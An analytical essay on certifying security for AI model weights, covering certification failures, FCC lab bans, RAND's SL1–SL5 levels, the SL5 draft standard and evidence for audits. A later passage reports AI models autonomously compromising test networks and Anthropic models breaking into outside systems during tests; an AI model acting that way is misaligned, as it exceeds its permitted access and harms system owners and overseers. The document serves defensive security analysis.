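In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on another part of Infineon's cryptographic software. The time the chip took for one calculation depended slightly on a secret number. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, Roche could recover the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a device that people use to log in to accounts. The attacker needed to get hold of the device, open it and use about €11,000 worth of equipment. According to Roche, the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations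 at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

Defenders of certification can reasonably reply that both discoveries took expert researchers considerable effort, that evaluators do not promise to find every flaw, and that certified chips might have been much worse without testing. Roche advised people that using a vulnerable YubiKey was still safer than using no such device. The 80 evaluations are still troubling because they were not 80 independent checks. Evaluators with similar training, methods and lists of known attacks can all miss the same flaw. A rival state that repeated an evaluation by the same method might therefore gain less assurance than it expected.

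These cases cannot show how often laboratories fail, because researchers publish the flaws they find, but nobody counts the flaws evaluators catch before a product goes on sale.

### Statistics on certified products

The sec-certs project, led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, has tried to study certified products as a whole. In *sec-certs: Examining the security certification practice for better vulnerability mitigation*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2024) used software to read tens of thousands of Common Criteria documents and match the products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, which suggests that parts of the certification process are linked to better security.

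The study cannot show that certification caused the difference, because careful companies may both choose demanding evaluations and write better software. The database also depends on what people report. Many more researchers examine a popular operating system than a specialised chip whose documents are confidential, so a short list of known flaws may reflect a lack of attention.

A related study by the same group, *Chain of Trust* (2024), traced references among 5,394 Common Criteria certificates. It found about a dozen components that at least a tenth of certified products relied on. An error in evaluating one of these can therefore affect hundreds of certificates, as the Infineon flaws did on a smaller scale. Data centres for model weights would probably share components too, since few companies make the most advanced AI chips. A tier scheme would need a way to reopen every affected certificate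 when someone finds a flaw in a shared component.

### The American exclusion of Chinese laboratories

In the United States, the dispute over laboratories has mostly concerned radio equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires tests of phones, routers and other devices that emit radio waves. A laboratory measures the emissions, and a telecommunications certification body reviews the results and decides whether to approve the device. Although these tests are not security evaluations, the laboratories see confidential designs before products go on sale, as a security laboratory does. RCR Wireless News' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices* reports that until 2025 the FCC accepted laboratories on their technical ability, without considering who owned them.

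The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) changed this, effective 8 September 2025. The rule bars any laboratory, certification body or laboratory accreditation body that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. An entity with at least 10% of the shares or votes counts as an owner. Every recognised body must declare that it has no such owner and report anyone who holds 5% or more.

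Prohibited entities include the governments of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which the Commerce Department classes as foreign adversaries. They also include companies on several other American lists, such as the lists of Chinese military companies and of firms linked to forced labour in Xinjiang. A company can be on the forced-labour list for reasons unrelated to how accurately its laboratory measures radio waves.

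A Chinese industry body, the Telecommunication Terminal Industry Forum Association, objected to the FCC's rule, saying the existing system had worked without any national security incident. It argued that laboratories do not modify products or hold information that could threaten national security, and that accreditation to the international standards should be enough. The FCC answered that compliance with those standards should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The Justice Department had advised the FCC that a hostile laboratory could collect trade secrets or deliberately overlook a dangerous device. The FCC described its rule as proactive, and could exclude a laboratory without finding that it had falsified a test.

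The FCC had never recognised an accreditation body based in a country without a mutual recognition agreement with the United States, and China had no such agreement. The laboratories in China on the FCC's list therefore held accreditation from bodies in the United States or partner countries, so lax Chinese accreditation cannot explain the exclusions either.

The FCC began proceedings against seven laboratories on the day the rule took effect, and the recognition of four others had already expired (FCC, 2025). In February 2026 it withdrew recognition from four laboratories in mainland China (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’*, 2026). By the end of April it had withdrawn or denied recognition in 23 cases (FCC, 2026). An order adopted the same day, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification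 Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (FCC, 2026), puts the number of laboratories it had ceased to recognise at 21. The higher figure probably includes applicants that had never held recognition.

*Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (Communications Daily, 2025) gives a total of 706 recognised laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies, so 21 is about 3%. Kharon, a business-risk data company, counted around 175 Chinese ones in 2025. Most Chinese laboratories had therefore passed the ownership test or had not yet failed it.

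### From ownership to location

The April 2026 order shifted the emphasis to laboratories' locations. It created a faster review for devices with new technology if they had been tested in the United States or in a country that grants American laboratories reciprocal treatment. It also required laboratories to disclose how many employees work on FCC tests and where. The FCC treated location as relevant to impartiality because it reasoned that a government can pressure people within its jurisdiction even if it owns no part of their employer. China's market regulator objected that the disclosure rule was inconsistent with the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The FCC replied that the provisions the regulator cited did not apply to requirements for accrediting laboratories.

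In a proposal published under the same title, the FCC (2026) asked whether it should reject every laboratory in a country without reciprocity, noting that it had recognised none of them before 2014. It also asked how well ISO/IEC 17025 prevented the theft of intellectual property, and whether to charge manufacturers perhaps $20,000 for each device tested in those countries before a ban took effect. A fee might persuade manufacturers to test elsewhere, but it would not stop a hostile laboratory from stealing their designs.

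The FCC adopted the wider ban on 29 October 2026, to take effect on 1 December 2028. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said that 82% of electronics were tested in China in 2025 and about 4% in the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). Because the ban depends on location, both state-owned laboratories in China and the Chinese branches of Western testing companies would lose recognition.

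The 2025 exclusions were based on laboratories' allegiance, not their competence. The 2026 ban combines security, legal control and trade concerns. The FCC wants laboratories to answer its enquiries, and it complained that foreign companies had used the rules on serving legal documents abroad to escape responsibility. It also wants other countries to accept American tests. Its security argument has some merit, since a laboratory under state pressure could do real harm however good its equipment. But the delay of more than two years suggests that the FCC did not consider every Chinese laboratory an urgent danger, or that it thought replacing them sooner would be too disruptive.

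### China's response

China had already retaliated against earlier American measures. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 China suspended the authority of US-based certification bodies to carry out follow-up factory inspections under its compulsory certification system. It also prohibited people and organisations in China from dealing with Compliance Testing LLC, an American company that it accused of helping the FCC. China was also responding to other disputes, including American restrictions on drones and additions to the forced-labour list.

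Until then, China had relied on American bodies to inspect factories for a system whose stated aims include national security. This is a rare example of a state trusting inspectors based in a rival state, although the system covers mass-market products and not closely guarded sites. The suspension took effect the day China announced it. In the announcement, China referred to American policy and gave no example of a poor inspection.

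After the October vote, China's commerce ministry called on the United States to rescind the ban and threatened further measures. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026), the ministry said it had repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement and that the Americans had responded negatively. Such an agreement might exempt laboratories in China from the 2028 ban, but the 2025 rule would still exclude those with a prohibited owner.

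### Factory audits as a model for data centres

The closest precedents for auditing a data centre are audits of the factories that make SIM cards and secure chips. A SIM factory loads each card with a secret key. Like model weights, these keys are valuable data that a thief can copy, and anyone who does may be able to listen to customers' calls.

The mobile operators' association GSMA has run a Security Accreditation Scheme for these factories since 2000. Under the Common Criteria, a chipmaker can get a separate certificate for a site and reuse it when several products are evaluated, which avoids repeated visits to the same factory.

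| | GSMA scheme for SIM production | Common Criteria site certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Auditors from specialist companies that GSMA appoints | An evaluation laboratory, whose work a national certification body reviews |
| What they check | Buildings, staff vetting, handling of keys, stock control, computers and networks | Physical, personnel and procedural security, control of designs and versions, secure delivery |
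| Usual length of result | One year after a first audit, two years after a renewal | Two years in the German scheme |
| Chinese sites | Accepted, including factories of Eastcompeace in Zhuhai and Wuhan Tianyu | No general bar; evaluations of Chinese chips normally cover the sites where they are designed and made |

Both schemes show that Chinese companies will admit outside auditors to sensitive sites when they want to sell abroad. GSMA chooses the auditors, so a factory has less room to shop for a lenient one, even though it pays for the audit. But operators are the main users of GSMA's certificates, so no government has to rely on the result. The same is true of NESAS, GSMA's scheme for network equipment.

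These audits are also designed for weaker attackers than those at the top of a scale for model weights. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents in which Britain's GCHQ described breaking into the networks of Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM maker, to obtain keys. Gemalto, which had factories in the GSMA scheme, concluded that GCHQ and the US National Security Agency had probably run an operation against it. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale from them. The documents also described intercepting keys in transit from SIM makers to operators, which securing factories would not have prevented.

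An audit of a data centre would have to go further than an audit of a SIM factory. Auditors can check each transfer of SIM keys because the keys leave the factory in batches, whereas model weights stay in use on thousands of chips while engineers connect remotely. Auditors would also need to test whether the staff could detect and stop a capable intruder, which they cannot establish by touring the building and reviewing its records.

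## Security levels written for model weights, 2023 to 2026

RAND published a security scheme for model weights in 2024, after an interim report in 2023. Unlike the auditors of SIM factories, RAND planned for a foreign state that might spend years trying to get in. The scheme sorted attackers into five classes, estimated which methods of theft each class could use, and described five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Most later proposals borrow its vocabulary, although RAND did not intend the levels as a standard.

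### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. Each class describes a kind of operation, so a powerful state can also carry out operations in the lower classes.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
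| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but more access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Legal cover, interception of communications and other state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

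RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. OC3 is the most mixed class, since it includes both a criminal gang and a disgruntled senior researcher. RAND combined them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

The dollar limits are less reliable than they appear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which ranks people who might misuse openly published models, places the Conti group's ransomware campaigns in a band from $1 million to $10 million. RAND puts many world-renowned criminal groups in OC3, which stops at $1 million. Two governments using different scales could therefore disagree about whether a certificate covers Conti. RAND also warns against judging states by the full price of an attack, because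 a state that has already paid to develop a hacking tool can reuse it for very little.

### From attackers to methods of theft

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribery, planting a job applicant, tampering with supplies, reading signals that leak from equipment, or an armed break-in. RAND included a method if it found a real case of its use, if several experts vouched that secret cases existed, or if the method was new and most of the experts who commented thought it would probably work.

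The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts estimated how feasible each method was, commented on draft scores and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods. The final scores roughly reflect the centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, and the researchers set aside opinions that known cases contradicted.

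A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. A defence belongs in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. The table applies this rule to seven methods from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
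| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | SL3 |
| Reading leaked signals (side channels) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Planting a job applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

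RAND used the rule only as a starting point and adjusted the levels after further rounds of consultation. Its counts of the methods that only OC4 or OC5 attackers could use also vary, with eight in the text, "about a dozen" in a summary, and nine in the full table of scores. This hardly matters in a guide for security teams, but a certifier would need a definite list.

RAND estimated how often each method would work against an average technology company with SL1 security, unless the method was aimed at a particular defence. It did not estimate how often an OC4 operation would defeat an SL4 site, so the scores also don't measure what a certificate would promise.

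Experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Rival states would probably have the same disagreements, which are widest at the levels meant to keep rival states out.

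### Outcomes and lists of measures

Each RAND level has a definition, which states an outcome, and a benchmark, which lists measures that should roughly achieve it. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Outcome | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to thwart amateur attempts | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Likely to thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
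| SL3 | Likely to thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, an elite outside team of test attackers, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely to thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

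Confidential computing uses features of the chip to protect data from the rest of the machine while the chip is working on it.

RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could satisfy every item on the SL3 list and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine. Another could achieve the SL3 outcome with different measures. When a company claims SL3, a foreign government needs to know whether it means that it has satisfied the list or achieved the outcome.

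Some items on the lists are also hard to check. An auditor can see whether visitors must leave their phones outside, but two auditors could count the "independent layers" at the same site differently. Other items, such as "significant investment in advanced security systems", have no threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, points out that RAND defines its attackers with numbers but attaches no probability to the word "likely". Two sites could therefore both fairly be described as likely to thwart an OC4 operation, yet face very different risks. If a site has a 90% chance of stopping each operation and faces ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With a 99% chance of stopping each, it is about 10%.

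RAND also assumes, in most of its analysis of states, that a foreign government is stealing the weights in secret. Rivals could not share this assumption. RAND warns that weights are much harder for a company to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. The same controls might therefore justify SL4 in one country but not in another.

### A companion scale for research ideas

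*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the RAND scheme to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker, and lists 44 attack vectors. Six of these are specific to ideas, including reading over someone's shoulder and drawing out a secret in conversation.

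The higher levels rely mainly on dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and separate network segments. ISL4 and ISL5 may involve shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its ideas, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas.

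This scale shows that foreign inspections may expose research even when they are safe for the weights. An inspector walking through a data centre has no realistic chance of carrying off terabytes of weights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights can leak through a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation.

### The SL5 draft standard

RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, now wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Contributors include security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the document does not present their help as an endorsement. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

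The draft puts model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in smaller isolated areas of this network called weight enclaves, each inside a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and engineers may not program interactively there. Researchers can try out new code on the network outside the enclaves.

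The enclave's most distinctive defence is a physical limit on how much data can leave per second. The limit works even if intruders have taken over the software and nobody has noticed. The draft sets no figure, but the effect is easy to calculate. The time needed to copy a model is

time = size of the file ÷ outbound rate.

A model of two terabytes contains 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 27 minutes. At one megabit a second, copying would take 185 days, even if the thief used the entire connection. One megabit a second is still enough for roughly 20,000 words of text a second. A thief who accepted a compressed model a quarter of the size would need 46 days, so a bandwidth limit must allow for compression.

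*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) pursues a similar aim by checking a model's outputs. The method is meant to make covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours, and so help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. Some of RAND's experts thought limiting output was extremely useful and caused little lost work, while others thought it was ineffective and very disruptive.

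The cap in the draft standard would disrupt training across several sites, because transfers between enclaves above the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of couriers carrying updates between sites once a day.

The chips in an enclave must protect the weights even from the computer that hosts them. They need a built-in identity, encrypted links to other chips, protection against tampering, and memory that the host cannot read. They must also support hardware attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it runs. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current products. For example, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. An attacker could also leak data by combining several operations that were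 each approved individually, which is a subtler danger.

The building would resemble the rooms where the United States handles its most sensitive intelligence. Staff would enter through double-doored vestibules, and at least two authorised people would be present at all times. Racks holding the weights would weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels and be rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

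The draft leaves open several questions that matter for recognition, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, how they should screen people who are not US citizens, and whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state. The company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and a rival state would almost certainly conclude that it does not.

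Accounts of what SL5 requires already differ. The Task Force's network serves no outside customers, while RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with one-way data links and mathematically verified components. Two sites could therefore both claim SL5 while doing different work under different restrictions.

### American foundations

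The draft standard supplements NIST SP 800-53, a public American catalogue of security controls, and much of the rest comes from American military and intelligence rules. Another state could adopt some of these texts, but it would have to replace the institutions behind them.

| Subject | American instrument | What another state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of controls | NIST SP 800-53; later, the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 | An agreed mapping to its own catalogue |
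| Buildings | ICD 705, the rules for rooms holding sensitive intelligence | Its own construction rules and someone to accredit the rooms |
| Leaking signals | TEMPEST/1-92 and NSA 94-106 | Agreed limits and laboratories able to measure them |
| Cables leaving the secure area | CNSSI 7003 | Its own rules for hardened and alarmed cable |
| Encryption between sites | FIPS 140-3, level 3 | Its own approved ciphers and validation programme |
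| Staff vetting | A private version of the SF-86 government form | Checks that its law permits and its records can support |
| Suppliers | NIST SP 800-161 | Its own list of suppliers it trusts |

The measurable requirements would transfer most easily. A Chinese laboratory could test whether a rack weakens signals by 100 decibels without trusting any American agency. It might have more trouble obtaining the full specification, since the draft cites copies of the two documents on leaking signals that are hosted on unofficial websites.

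Chips are harder to replace because attestation relies on keys that the manufacturer installs. An American chipmaker's signature gives little assurance to a government that suspects the company of cooperating with American intelligence, and Huawei's signature gives little to one that suspects it of cooperating with Chinese intelligence. Technical ideas are easier to share between rival states than trust is. Ascend-CC, one of the two approaches that Thiergart and colleagues consider promising for closing gaps in current chips, comes from research on Huawei's Ascend processors.

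RAND's benchmarks refer to US government standards even at levels well below SL5: a network security model from SL1 upwards, Defense Department contractor rules at SL3, and federal cloud requirements at SL4. Replacing them might be tedious, but governments have matched one list of security controls to another before.

Testing would be more difficult. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead researcher on the 2024 scheme, proposes an American effort to reach SL5. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, because commercial testers cannot reproduce what states do. The agencies would use unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. This would probably be the best available test of an SL5 site, but the agencies could not show a rival the results without revealing their methods.

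### What companies and laws require

Companies promised levels of protection before anyone had agreed how to measure them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale most directly. It calls for security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could seriously help people who want to misuse them, and for SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Nevo objects that SL2 would not stop a cybercrime syndicate or an insider, even though such a model might help someone cause mass casualties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the phrase "generally aligned" as vague.

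Anthropic first applied its own standard, ASL-3, to a model in May 2025. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. ASL-3 resembles SL3, but the similar names could easily mislead a foreign reader because ASL-3 is narrower. RAND's OC3 includes a senior member of the research team who steals the weights.

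OpenAI's 2025 framework also required stronger safeguards for more capable models, but Nevo found no commitment in it to concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These criticisms concern documents from 2025, and companies often revise such policies.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their leading models. RAND leaves published models out of its scheme because securing one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. A Chinese certificate would therefore matter mainly for models that a company had kept private, or for foreign models hosted in China.

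The law mostly lets companies choose their own security level. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the riskiest models to set a "security goal" naming the attackers they intend to resist. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the company expects. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A regulator can hold a company to its own description, but because neither text sets a numbered tier, a foreign government cannot assume that two compliant companies are equally secure.

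### One data centre on several scales

A hypothetical developer keeps its weights in one guarded data centre. Staff can use the model only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and several people must approve any sensitive access. The company runs an insider-threat programme, pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, and otherwise meets RAND's lists up to SL3. But the site has an internet connection, no confidential computing and no hardware limit on output. Researchers discuss their methods in a shared document system open to the whole technical staff.

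| Scale | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, weights | SL3 | It lacks the isolation and hardware protection of SL4 |
| RAND, insights | No higher than ISL2 | Research knowledge is neither classified nor divided |
| SL5 draft standard | Does not comply | There is no partial grade |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Enough for dangerous misuse and faster AI research; too low for automated research | The thresholds are SL2, SL3 and SL4 |
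| Anthropic's ASL-3, 2025 | Probably meets it | The attackers are similar and the insiders less capable |
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on the company's goal | It could pass if it named no attacker above OC3 |
| California law | No grade | The company must publish and follow its own framework |
| China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme | Probably level 3 or above | The level reflects the harm from damage to the system, whatever its defences |
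| Common Criteria | No assurance level for the site | Individual products inside it may have certificates |

The same building is at level 3 on two of these scales for unrelated reasons. An official who saw "level 3" on both an American and a Chinese document might wrongly think the two ratings were the same assessment of its defences.

Suppose the company installs a hardware cap that would make copying its weights take many months. This could be the most effective improvement available, but the site would remain at SL3 because it still lacks other SL4 measures. Vendors similarly received no credit under the Orange Book for features outside its fixed classes. A recognising state would learn more from a certificate that listed important controls alongside the level.

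### AI attackers and the life of a grade

Some of RAND's definitions go out of date faster than others. OC5 attackers have expertise "years ahead" of public knowledge, so that class becomes more capable as public knowledge advances. OC1 to OC4 have fixed budgets, which buy more when attacks become cheaper. RAND expected some of this, describing its scores as current estimates and marking several methods, including social engineering and attacks on AI software, as likely to change very rapidly.

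In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to take over a small, weakly defended test network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest of these, a simulated company network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

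GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five runs at the median cost, and an OC3 budget would pay for almost 6,000. RAND assumes in its classes that money buys skilled people's time, but in these runs a few hundred dollars also bought much of the skill.

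The test is strong evidence that software defences have become easier to attack, but weak evidence about a well-staffed, physically isolated site. It does not show that any amateur can now steal from a data centre. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The models did not have to bribe a guard, enter a building or cross a gap between networks. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. A real attacker would have to get around those safeguards, or obtain or steal an unrestricted model of similar ability.

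Defenders can use the same models. A developer could attack a replica of its own network after every major change, and 100 runs at the median cost would come to $16,800. Unlike an intruder, it would have the network's full design and no need to hide. Nevo nevertheless expects attackers to adopt new tools faster, because defenders have to evaluate them, obtain approvals and coordinate changes to critical systems. Finding a flaw also helps only if someone fixes it in time. After the December result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

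A certificate could deal with this by naming the attacker's tools as well as the budget. It might define an OC3 attacker as ten professionals with $1 million and the best AI model they could realistically obtain on a stated date. Assessors could then repeat the software tests whenever a much stronger model appeared. A fixed term would be a poor substitute for retesting, because only eight months separated the first success against the institute's weak network from the result on its hardest one, far less than the usual life of a Common Criteria certificate.

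Some controls should stay effective longer. A hardware limit on output still forces a thief to wait, because a better hacking model does not increase the capacity of a cable. The limit can fail in other ways, for example if engineers raise it to speed up their work or if models become easier to compress. Assessors could check both without repeating the whole audit. Controls that depend on software having no discoverable flaws, or on staff recognising a false message, would need testing far more often.

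## Who checks the levels, and what they are allowed to see, 2025 to 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level for stopping criminal groups and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

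Faisal's account does not date the reviews or explain how the reviewers reached their ratings. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who had studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The reported result, "at or just below" level 3, could mean a pass or a fail. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, gives it as "at or below" level 3, which could mean any level from SL1 to SL3.

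### What an outside rating can establish

As with product grades, outsiders can refute a rating more easily than they can confirm it. One missing measure is enough to fail the SL3 list, and an outsider might learn of it from a published policy or a former employee. To confirm SL3, someone has to check every measure and look for undisclosed copies of the weights, which requires access.

Anthropic's documents support much of the low rating, because its ASL-3 standard covers fewer insiders than SL3. Its February 2026 risk report leaves out of scope anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when the company widened the exclusion eight days before first applying ASL-3 to a model.

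An insider outside the scope might still fail, because some controls hinder everyone, so Anthropic's complaint about access is a fair criticism of the method. But access could have revealed further gaps as easily as better protection, and the company did not publish evidence that would settle the question.

### Seven kinds of evidence

Assessors can look at a company's security in more or less depth. The table gives rough estimates for seven kinds of evidence.

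| Evidence | What it can prove | How soon it goes stale | What the assessor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the company admits or promises | At the next change to its systems | What the company chooses to tell |
| Document review | Whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence | Within months | Written accounts of defences and known gaps |
| Interviews | Whether staff know the procedures and say they follow them | As people and habits change | Who has access, and perhaps who is unhappy |
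| Site inspection | That walls, guards and machines match their description | Years for buildings, days for routines | Layout, equipment and glimpses of research |
| Penetration test | That a way in exists, or that one team did not find one | At the next major software change or advance in hacking tools | A working plan of attack |
| Continuous monitoring | That the rules held on the systems covered | Soon after the data stop | Daily operations |
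| Hardware attestation | That a genuine chip started approved software | When the software restarts or someone finds a flaw in the chip | The type of chip and a fingerprint of the software |

Company statements are most credible when they are unflattering. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other frontier developer could reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of software flaws. Its claims about the strength of its security are harder to use. The February report lists ten controls, including a limit on outbound data, approval by a second employee for access to the weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. It doesn't give the size of the outbound limit, which determines whether copying the weights takes minutes or months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, notes that the August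 version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six. Readers therefore cannot fully rely on any one of the ten.

A company can also make an honest statement that is wrong because it overlooked evidence. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company discovered the mistake in August while gathering material for a review by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI systems, before METR had read any of it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

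METR's work for Anthropic also shows what a document review can do, although it concerned the automation of AI research, not the protection of weights. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined Anthropic's February report using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR could compare the public and private versions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

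In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered. If a security review took as long, the network it described might have changed by the time it was published.

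Interviews can reveal habits that the documents leave out. But they depend on candour, and staff may know only their own part of the system. They are also risky between rivals, because a foreign interviewer would meet the people with access to the weights and could pass their names to an intelligence service looking for recruits.

Site inspections are good for checking physical barriers. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building other employees cannot enter. An inspector could confirm these in an afternoon. But most of Anthropic's ten controls are software settings. The company also offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so inspecting every place that holds the weights would probably need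 the consent of several companies.

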